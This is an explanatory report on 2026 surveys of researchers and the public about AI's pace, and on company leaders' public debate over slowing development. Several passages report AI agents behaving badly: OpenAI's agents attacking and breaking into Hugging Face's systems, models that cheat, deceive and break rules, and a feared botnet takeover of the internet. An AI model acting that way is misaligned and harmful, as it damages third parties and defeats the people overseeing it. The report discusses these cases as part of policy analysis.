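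Both questions were about progress and development, so the answers don't show whether researchers think companies are deploying agents too soon.

There seems to be no comparable survey of AI researchers from after July 2026, and no later round of the AI Impacts survey, so it is unclear whether the incidents and the rapid growth in the use of agents in 2026 have changed researchers' minds.

### What a person's greatest worry reveals

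*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) brought the UCL results to a wider audience in March 2026. It analyzed 4,260 responses and found that 87% of researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, while 9% thought the risks were greater. This is weak evidence about the pace researchers want, because a researcher can believe AI will do more good than harm and still want it deployed more slowly.

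O'Donovan and colleagues also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted 3,718 written answers into categories. The most common worries were malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and job loss (7%). Only 3% named existential risk, and 1.6% named the speed of development. Another 1% were most worried that progress might stall.

A researcher's greatest worry doesn't reveal whether they want AI to slow down, so the 3% figure isn't evidence that few do, though people sometimes cite it that way. Of two researchers who worry most about criminals using AI, one might want companies to delay new models so that banks can prepare, while the other might want faster releases so that defenders get better tools first. Each person could also name only one main worry, so someone who chose misinformation might still think that AI has a 10% chance of causing human extinction,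 and might want a pause for that reason. In the AI Impacts survey, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave a chance of at least 10% to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the wording of the question.

The 3% figure for existential risk also depends on how one sorts the answers. UCL counted alignment and control (4%), superintelligent or sentient systems (2%) and the disempowerment of humans (1%) separately. Together with existential risk, these make up about 10% of the answers, or slightly less if some answers fell into more than one category. About the same share named malicious use.

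O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology", in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. The written answers suggest that researchers think mainly about how people will use AI. But 51% of the same researchers agreed that AGI is inevitable, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they expect nothing extraordinary.

They also criticize the design of the AI Impacts survey. In their view, asking researchers for the probability of human extinction treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future, and reveals little about how uncertain they are or how much they disagree. They add that an organization focused on existential risk ran the survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that other AI researchers have objected to the survey's framing and its funding links with effective altruism, a movement that tries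 to do the most good with limited resources.

Answers to the AI Impacts survey support part of this criticism. AI Impacts asked some researchers for the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, and the typical answer was 17 years away. It asked others for the probability that this would happen by certain dates, and their answers implied 34 years. Forecasts that vary this much with the form of the question are not very reliable. Grace and colleagues acknowledge such effects and say that AI researchers have no unusual skill at forecasting. But the criticism applies much less to the question about pace, because researchers know what they would prefer even if they can't predict what will happen.

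### Other groups of experts

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, received 475 responses to a survey of its members. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 77% of respondents prioritized designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, while 23% prioritized pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI) directly. Most respondents (76%) thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

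The 77% figure is hard to interpret as an opinion about speed, because few people would oppose an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and a company could claim to pursue one while releasing a new agent every month. The other result may be indirectly relevant to speed, since someone who doubts that current methods will lead to AGI has less reason to want a pause to prevent it.

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, surveyed foreign policy experts in the spring of 2026. Only 5% expected domestic institutions, such as regulators and courts, to keep up with AI, according to Brandt and Segal in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*. Outpacing institutions' ability to oversee AI is one of the three ways in which deployment could be too fast.

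However, the result is a forecast, not a judgment of how institutions are doing now. CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order* questionnaire asked how well institutions in different countries will have kept pace with AI's capabilities by 2035. The five possible answers ran from "badly lagging" to "broadly keeping pace", with a neutral answer in the middle, so the other 95% didn't all predict that institutions would fall behind.

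The 5% also represents only about a dozen people. Brandt and Segal report 362 responses in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, but 119 respondents stopped before the section that included this question, so at most 243 answered it. CFR recruited from its own members and a network of foreign policy institutes. Among those who described themselves, 84% were based in North America, 17% worked mainly in AI or computer science research, and 41% were 65 or older. The respondents probably know more about treaties and ministries than about software agents, so they can reasonably judge institutions but not the agents' reliability.

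### What the public thinks

In February 2026 the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 American adults about the pace of AI's advance. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 63% said AI is advancing too quickly, 19% said at about the right pace and 2% said too slowly. The other 16% weren't sure.

Two YouGov polls for *The Economist* show how the available answers can affect the result, so the lower figure in the second poll does not necessarily mean that people had become less worried. YouGov's *Most Americans say artificial intelligence (AI) development moving too fast* (2026) reports that in early May, 71% of Americans thought AI development was moving too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 2% thought it was too slow. Three weeks later, 65% answered "too quickly", according to YouGov's *More expect artificial intelligence (AI) to affect economy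 negatively than positively* (2026).

A more likely explanation is that YouGov offered a "not sure" option only in the second poll. The shares in the first poll add up to 100%, while 12% of people in the second chose none of the three answers about speed. Among the rest, 74% answered "too quickly", slightly more than in the first poll. YouGov's *Plus polling on AI, military spending, nuclear energy, and nuclear weapons* reported 63% in late July, which becomes 71% by the same calculation, and Pew's February figure becomes 75%. So American opinion probably changed very little during those months.

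In late September, a newer poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, found nearly the same majority. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI technology in the United States was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 27% thought the pace was about right.

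These questions were about how fast AI is advancing or developing. In a Fox News poll about the *use* of AI, which is closer to deployment, six in ten voters thought it was moving too quickly and one in three thought the pace was about right (Bevan, 2026, *To AI or Not To AI?*). Those results are close to the ones for development, which may mean that people object equally to both or that they don't distinguish between them.

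Other questions resemble these but measure something different. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that in March a slight majority of Americans thought AI was developing faster than they had expected, but people can be surprised by a technology's speed and still be pleased about it.

People's answers also depend on what "AI" brings to mind. When Pew asked for the first type of AI people thought of, 29% mentioned chatbots and 8% mentioned robots or science fiction. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned AI agents, and fewer than 0.5% mentioned driverless cars. The 63% who told Pew that AI is advancing too quickly were therefore probably not judging robotaxis or coding agents. They may well dislike those too, but Pew's question didn't measure that.

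Some people do have autonomous machines in mind. Ortutay and Sanders interviewed a truck driver in rural Minnesota whose main concern about AI was the loss of jobs, including his own, to self-driving trucks. His objection would remain even if the trucks never crashed. Engineers and the public may be talking about different harms when they discuss whether deployment is too fast.

### What people want done about it

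People can think AI is moving too quickly without supporting any particular remedy, and polls about remedies are more sensitive to wording. In September 2026 Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a proposal in Congress to pause the development of advanced AI until a new regulator had set rules, and to ban superintelligent AI permanently. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that 68% supported the proposal and 25% opposed it. Support was 72% among Democrats, 70% among independents and 63% among Republicans.

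Voters had to accept or reject a ban on superintelligence and a pause together, so the 68% doesn't measure support for a pause alone. Common Dreams didn't give the exact question or say who paid for the poll.

Voters favored a milder remedy in a poll that offered more choices. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June and found that a majority preferred measures for deploying AI safely to either a ban or no rules (*AI Safety Majority Report*, 2026). This is consistent with the Data for Progress poll, because voters who would accept a pause when the only alternative is to oppose it may still prefer safety rules when they can choose them. But a middle option also tends to attract people who haven't thought much about the subject.

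Voters may also feel strongly about AI when a pollster mentions it but care more about other things. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that half of the 1,502 registered voters in another September poll thought AI was moving too fast, yet AI came last on a list of 13 issues they cared about. The poll was for a new organization launched by Alex Bores, a former congressional candidate whom the AI industry had opposed. Although its sponsor had reason to want a high figure, the poll found less concern about speed than the Associated Press and NORC did, so advocacy groups probably did not invent the public's unease.

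In a March poll by Ipsos, 66% of Americans wanted AI development to be slower, and 76% thought that people have to keep up with it, according to Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026). If the same people answered both questions, at least 42% held both views. The two can be consistent. For example, an accountant might wish that AI would slow down and also think she had better learn to use it before her colleagues do.

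The clearest question about a trade-off comes from Britain, where King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest, study finds* reported that 66% of the public supported close regulation of AI firms even if it slowed development and innovation. This result is more informative than one from a question about regulation alone because respondents were told of a drawback, although slower innovation in general is easier to accept than a delayed treatment for one's own illness.

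This table gives the main results about speed and about what to do:

| Source | Who answered | When | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | AI researchers | October 2023 | Development | 35% wanted slower progress, 38% faster, 27% the current speed |
| Tech Brew, on the UCL survey | AI researchers | June and July 2024 | Development | About 40% rejected "as quickly as possible"; 29% agreed |
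| Brandt and Segal | Foreign policy experts | April to June 2026 | Oversight in 2035 | 5% expected institutions to keep up |
| Bevan, on the Fox News poll | US voters | Early 2026 | Use | About 60% too quickly, 33% about right |
| Gottfried and colleagues | US adults | February 2026 | Development | 63% too quickly, 19% about right, 2% too slowly |
| YouGov | US adults | May 2026 | Development | 71% too fast, 27% about right, 2% too slow |
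| AI Policy Institute | US likely voters | June 2026 | Deployment | Most preferred safety measures to a ban or no rules |
| Ortutay and Sanders | US adults | September 2026 | Development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Common Dreams, on the Data for Progress poll | US likely voters | September 2026 | Development | 68% for a pause and a ban on superintelligence, 25% against |

### The gap between researchers and the public

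AI researchers are far more optimistic than the public about what AI will do for people. O'Donovan and colleagues compared their survey of researchers with a 2023 survey of the British public by the Office for National Statistics. Among the public, 28% thought the risks of AI outweighed the benefits, compared with 9% of researchers. Another 36% of the public thought AI could have no positive effect on people's lives, a view shared by fewer than 1% of researchers. The researchers came from 92 countries, but those working in Britain gave broadly similar answers to the group as a whole.

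The two groups agree much more about the harms. Both chose disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime as the three most likely. The public's next concern was worse customer service, while the researchers' was less contact between people. The concern about customer service is a complaint about deployment from people who have to deal with the results. Researchers who build language models may never have struggled to get past one to reach a person.

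O'Donovan and colleagues describe another survey, of 2,352 AI scientists, in which 41% saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public. They also cite an earlier Pew survey in which both experts and the public wanted more regulation.

Knowledge probably explains some of the gap. In the AI Impacts survey, about 55% of researchers thought people's concerns about future risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. But researchers' jobs and reputations also depend on AI, and people who think a technology is useless or harmful seldom choose a career in it. In the UCL survey, researchers at companies were more likely than others to think the public worries too much. This could reflect their closer knowledge of the products, their financial interest in them, or both.

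The difference between the 35% of researchers who wanted slower progress and the 63% of Americans who think AI is advancing too quickly is a poor measure of how much the two groups disagree about pace. The researchers were surveyed around the world in 2023 and the Americans in 2026, after two and a half years of rapid progress. The questions also differ, since a person may think AI is advancing too quickly for schools or workers to adapt without believing that a slower pace would be best for humanity. A fair comparison would require asking both groups the same question in the same month.

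### Low response rates and old answers

About 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts reached took part in its survey. This biases the results only if respondents think differently from those who didn't respond. AI Impacts kept its invitations vague to avoid mainly attracting people with strong views about risk, and offered $50 after a trial showed that payment increased the response rate. Grace and colleagues report in the journal version of the study that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. That is reassuring, but it doesn't show whether people within each group who wanted slower progress were more likely to answer.

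UCL paid nobody and had a lower response rate. It invited 99,516 authors, of whom 7.6% started the survey, and analysed 4,260 responses, or 4.3% of those invited. If researchers who think the risks of AI outweigh the benefits were half as likely to respond as everyone else, perhaps because they had less interest in the field, their true share would be about 16% rather than 9%. The share who thought the benefits were at least as great as the risks would be about 80% rather than 87%. Low response rates are therefore unlikely to explain a majority that large, but they could easily have produced the narrow lead for faster progress in the AI Impacts survey.

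Response rate is also a poor way to rank surveys. Pew's was only 3%, counting everyone who declined to join its panel or later dropped out. But Pew recruits people at random and can compare them with the whole population by age, education, party and vote in the last election, then give more weight to groups with too few members in the sample. Surveys of AI researchers can't be adjusted this way nearly as well, because nobody has a complete list of AI researchers to compare the respondents with.

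The age of the researcher surveys is a more serious problem than their response rates. UCL's paper appeared in March 2026, but its respondents answered in June and July 2024, before today's agents existed. Researchers' opinions can change quickly. In the 2022 round of the AI Impacts survey, researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060. The date was 2047 in the 2023 round, about 14 months later.

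Opinions about pace may have changed since then. Researchers who have watched agents break rules may have become more cautious, while others may have decided that earlier fears were exaggerated. AI Impacts could find out by putting its 2023 question again to researchers who publish in the same six conferences and journals. It could also add a question about deployment, such as whether companies should wait longer before letting agents spend money or change live software without a person's approval.

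## How experts and company leaders have divided in public over the pace

In the summer of 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed a statement about the pace of AI, and the heads of the largest companies then argued about it in public. The debate was almost entirely about development, and hardly anyone asked companies to withdraw agents already on sale or release new ones more slowly. These statements are therefore only indirect evidence about whether deployment has been too fast.

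### From a pause to the means of slowing down

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted laboratories and outside experts to use the pause to agree on safety rules, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. No leading company stopped, and Elon Musk, who signed the letter, started his own AI company, xAI, the same year.

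In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), people inside the companies made a more modest request. The 1,171 signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" that are "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

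They wanted the ability to slow down but did not call for a slowdown. The leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research. If models then improve faster than people can learn to understand or control them, governments and companies may want more time. But competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody has a reliable way to slow everyone at once.

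People could sign this without agreeing on whether it was time to slow down. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, wrote in a personal comment that people must coordinate to slow the race to survive. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, only wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, said "they don't want a pause".

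### Amodei's argument

By September, Amodei wanted a slowdown, though he had earlier dismissed even that as untenable because authoritarian countries would carry on regardless. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for his new position. One is that AI has improved drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it now helps to build its successors. The other is the July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

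He still thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because nobody would have known what to do with the time. Models then could not act coherently as agents or deceive people much. Using them to study how AI might go wrong would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models give researchers plenty to study.

This resembles the economists' argument that a delay is only as useful as what people learn during it. But a delay in 2023 could have given governments, not only alignment researchers, time to start tracking advanced chips, training inspectors and giving an agency the power to halt a training run. None of that work requires a model that can deceive anyone. Three years later, Amodei and the other signatories complained that the world lacked such tools.

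Someone could also use his reasoning in 2029 to argue that the models of 2026 were too primitive to justify slowing down. He could reply that today's models already cheat and attack in ways researchers can study.

Amodei believes that even "an extra year or two" spent on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. That depends on how productive the research would be. Two years of it would remove 75% of the risk if each year removed half of what remained, but only 19% if each year removed a tenth.

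He proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law makes this difficult.
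3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify what the other does.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. At the end of November, in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but outlined a law to slow companies down. It would require them to assess risks, submit to outside testing and let evaluators work inside the company. The government could block companies from releasing a dangerous model, or from training it or using it internally.

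The law would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. For perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model, a company could not use it to improve future ones. If training finished on March 1, the company's researchers could not use the model for that work until at least April 30. The waiting period alone would not stop the company from selling the model to customers on March 2.

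Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the company also delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside test of Amodei's first reason. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that, over 11 weeks, a small team reviewed internal data on released and unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change.

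The main measure is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

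METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If Anthropic is moving at 1.9 times its old pace, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and the company would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without it. If the true figure is nearer 1.4, AI would be adding only about 0.3. Either would be a real speed-up, but neither shows that AI can run the process without people.

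Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. Agents have done worse when they had to choose a problem or notice that an experiment was flawed, and research involves a lot of both. However, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up of its own, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. It attributed one model's above-trend score to more computing power and investment in the organization.

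A month later the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, as reported in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both claims may be true. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, a laboratory might need increasing help from AI just to keep up its old pace, and AI would then be a major factor in progress that wasn't accelerating. Google's situation may also have changed in that month, or Kavukcuoglu may have been describing it more generously.

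So there is good evidence for Amodei's premise at Anthropic, although the size of the effect is uncertain. The evidence that it holds across the industry is much weaker.

### Pacing under common rules

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supports pacing. He wrote that AI will keep improving rapidly, "but it should be slower than it otherwise could be", because it takes time to monitor models and to make a documented case that they are safe. Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, reports that OpenAI also wants national testing requirements and shared measures of progress toward recursive self-improvement. Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer".

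OpenAI's conduct makes such statements harder to believe. On September 29 it announced products meant to make AI more persistent and independent in everyday life. The same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's agents attacked anyone (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). This conduct also strengthens the case for rules that would bind OpenAI along with everyone else.

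Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chairman, agrees with Amodei's direction and has proposed a standards body to test models for dangers to national security. He would model it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers, and have the industry pay for it. Industry funding could let the body match AI companies' salaries and buy enough computing power for large tests, which public agencies struggle to do, but the companies would then be paying their own examiner. The stockbrokers' regulator answers to a federal agency that can overrule it, and an AI body would need something similar. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, likes the idea of deliberate pacing but objects to leaving it to "a handful of entities".

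Musk, who wrote that "Dario is right", suggests that competitors spend a week or two testing each other's models before release. Competitors have the expertise to find faults and a strong incentive to look hard for them. But they also have an incentive to exaggerate what they find, because delaying a rival's model gives them more time to sell their own.

### An immediate pause

The forecasters at the AI Futures Project want the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown with China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, they would have the United States resume, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over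 China would allow.

He also estimates how much time Amodei's waiting periods would buy. The table gives the middle of a wide range of possible delays:

| Waiting period | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can automate nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, as Anthropic has adopted | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days, as Amodei proposes for the law | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

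Lifland expects the six-week delay in pretraining to postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues in the meantime. He thinks this is a slight underestimate. The estimate comes from the AI Futures Project's own model of AI progress and depends on that model's assumptions. But unless it is far too low, the waiting period alone would not provide the extra year or two that Amodei says could make such a difference, and he would need other limits as well.

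Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He argues that slowing down a little is no use and that the driver has to stop. He considers the possibility that only six more generations of models separate the start of recursive self-improvement from the most dangerous systems. In that case, a 14-day wait for each generation would add up to 12 weeks.

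Amodei's main objection to a pause is that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. Lifland's plan accounts for this by letting the United States resume if talks fail, but someone would have to decide when they had failed, and China could keep negotiating while it caught up. A pause might show that America was serious, as Lifland hopes, or it might give China less reason to offer anything in return.

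Andrew Lensen, who lectures on AI at Victoria University of Wellington, would love to see a global agreement but finds it hard to imagine at present. He told Tribe (2026), in *Should we put the brakes on AI?*, that the treaty protecting the ozone layer succeeded because industry had a clear alternative to the harmful chemicals and could switch at a modest cost. The Paris Agreement on climate change had neither advantage, and the world missed its target of limiting warming to 1.5°C. AI looks more like climate change in this respect, because a company that gives up a more capable model has no close substitute to sell.

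### Leaving it to each company

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, rejects a coordinated slowdown. He argues that every laboratory has the responsibility, the incentive and the ability to train its models safely, and that companies face "significant liability" if they cause harm. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said "We don't need any new laws" and thinks each company should pace itself until it is confident in its product.

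This argument has some merit. A company knows its own models better than any regulator does, and it can delay a model's release immediately without anyone's permission. Amodei provides some of the best evidence that competition can improve safety. When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

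But competition for recruits affects only practices that recruits can see and care about, and the same is true of competition for customers. Hugging Face was not a customer testing OpenAI's agents when those agents broke into its systems, so it couldn't have protected itself by choosing a safer supplier. The models of racing also show that even careful companies may release too early if waiting means losing the market.

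Liability is also unlikely to be enough. Amodei wants to keep it but says companies need regulation as well. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who is much more critical of Anthropic, agrees. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) also points out that Anthropic leads its rivals toward better safety practices partly by racing ahead of them, which encourages them to race too.

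Zuckerberg's own staff are divided. Meta's chief scientist for AI, a vice president for AI research and the director of alignment and risk all signed the July statement, in which they said competition discourages any company from slowing down alone.

### Washington and Beijing

President Trump opposes slowing down because of competition with China. He told reporters in September that the United States is ahead and that "whoever wins AI, wins". This is a serious objection to the United States slowing down alone. Suppose America leads by a year and halves its speed while China continues at America's old pace. China would catch up in two years, when America would be a year behind where it would otherwise have been. So a one-year lead allows at most one year of delay before China catches up, however gradually America slows down. A longer delay would require an agreement with China or some way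 to slow it down.

Amodei thinks the lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions and wants to preserve it by restricting exports of advanced chips. He calls a Chinese lead a grave danger to the world. Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*.

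China has some reason to be suspicious, because Amodei is asking it to cooperate on safety while the United States limits its access to chips. The Soviet Union was similarly suspicious of the American nuclear plan of 1946, which it saw as an attempt to make America's lead permanent. But Guo's reply does not make clear whether China would accept limits that applied equally to both countries. The two governments have taken at least one small step together. Amodei notes that the White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

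Even as Trump opposed a slowdown and promised to keep America ahead, his officials delayed products. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to postpone the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials decided that it had similar capabilities. Nolan says these restrictions had few rules and little transparency, but they are the clearest case in this dispute of someone slowing deployment.

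### Harms that already exist

Some academics worry that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI is already doing, and suspect that it benefits AI companies. Lensen suggests being "a bit sceptical" of technology leaders, who may be promoting the danger as marketing or to keep out new competitors. He wants New Zealand to set up an AI institute to deal with existing and possible future harms, and to use AI critically rather than for its own sake.

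A small country can do this without waiting for the United States or China, and it would learn how AI affects its own schools, hospitals and workplaces. Lensen recognizes that it could do little about a dangerous model trained abroad. He doesn't treat the two sets of harms as competing priorities, and they need not be. Records of what agents do in hospitals would help regulators whether or not anyone trains a superintelligence.

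In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) focuses on power. He agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes serious harm more likely, but objects to letting the industry police itself, especially when Amodei's company is winning the race. This objection is compatible with everything Amodei says about the danger. Amodei partly meets it by asking for laws and government powers, but until those exist, Anthropic decides how long its waiting period lasts.

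### Who would slow what

| Person | What they would slow | Who should set the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Development, and the release of models that pose unacceptable risks | Companies with outside evaluators at first, then governments |
| Altman | Development | Companies together, under national rules |
| Hassabis | Development | Companies and governments, with an industry-funded body to set standards |
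| Lifland | Development, starting with a pause | Governments, through an international deal |
| Zuckerberg | Neither, beyond what a company chooses | Each company |
| Huang | Neither, beyond what a company chooses | Each company, guided by the market |
| Trump | Neither as a general policy, though his officials delayed some releases | Companies policing themselves, with occasional orders from officials |
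| Lensen | Development if countries could agree, and careless use in the meantime | Public institutions |

Some campaigners deliberately focus on the development of AI rather than its deployment. Amadori, of the campaign group ControlAI, argues that people will survive superintelligent AI only if governments restrict its development worldwide, and that restricting deployment would not be enough. Limits on deployment would come too late if a model escaped during training.

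Slower development would eventually slow deployment, because customers would wait longer for more capable agents. It would also give employers, regulators and insurers more time to learn how current agents fail.

### The accord, the evaluators and the lawsuit

On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that Trump called "morally binding". The companies accepted "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. In *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Mascellino (2026) describes the accord as voluntary, so a company that broke it would risk embarrassment but not a fine.

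The accord does not commit anyone to slow down, which helps explain why Zuckerberg's and Huang's companies could sign it alongside Amodei's. It refers vaguely to possible future laws. Amodei called it only "a start". David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, announced that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

Efforts to embed evaluators have made more practical progress. OpenAI made the same commitment as Anthropic, and by the end of November Anthropic reported that it had begun working with embedded evaluators. They are to have offices, access badges and company laptops. Amodei compares them to the supervisors governments sometimes place inside banks, but bank supervisors have government authority. Embedded evaluators can report problems but depend on the company or a regulator to act.

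METR's recent work at Anthropic shows what such access can uncover. Anthropic's public risk report in August described a significant speed-up from AI that had not yet reached a factor of two. The private version was less definite, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company considered a higher figure plausible. METR used one of the private indicators to calculate a speed-up of 1.97.

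The public statement may have been accurate, but a reader would not have guessed from it how close the company was to its early warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed that threshold.

The same work shows the limits of access that a company grants. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that evidence had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. Readers know that evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR about what it contains. A government agency with a legal right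 to the full data could check METR's conclusions without publishing anything that would help a competitor.

Antitrust law is an obstacle to agreements between companies. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, now called SpaceXAI. They alleged that the leaders' public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety. Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for an exemption.

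Antitrust law exists partly to stop competitors from agreeing to offer customers less, and a joint slowdown could be such an agreement. But executives who separately reach the same opinion have not made an agreement, so the subscribers would need to show more than similar statements. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could tell companies, for example, that they may share test results but not release dates. A law that set one waiting period for everyone would avoid the problem, because the companies would not have to agree on anything.

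### What signatures and statements are worth

It's impossible to tell from the signatures on the July statement what share of AI employees agree with it, because there is no count of the people who saw it and declined. The 1,171 signatories would be 23% of those eligible if 5,000 people could have signed, but 6% if 20,000 could have. Those who didn't sign may have disagreed, worried about their jobs, or never heard of it. The request was also mild enough for people with very different opinions to accept, so it would be a mistake to count the signatories as supporters of an immediate slowdown.

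Their jobs are more informative than their number, because the chief scientists of rival companies see models that nobody outside has used. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that capability had jumped once and the pace had otherwise not changed. The scores of its unreleased models make that much harder to believe. Insiders were right to think they knew something the public didn't, but knowing how fast a model is improving does not make them experts on Chinese policy or on how quickly hospitals can adapt.

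METR's estimate deserves more weight than any signature. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment for the work. According to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration. If the data changed their minds, that makes the estimate more convincing.

A resignation is also a bigger sacrifice than a signature. Jacob Coxon, a leading researcher at Anthropic, left and told the BBC that without a slowdown there was "a strong chance that we could all die in the immediate future". Giving up such a job is good evidence that he believes this, but much weaker evidence that he is right. Public resignations also leave out the views of researchers who aren't alarmed.

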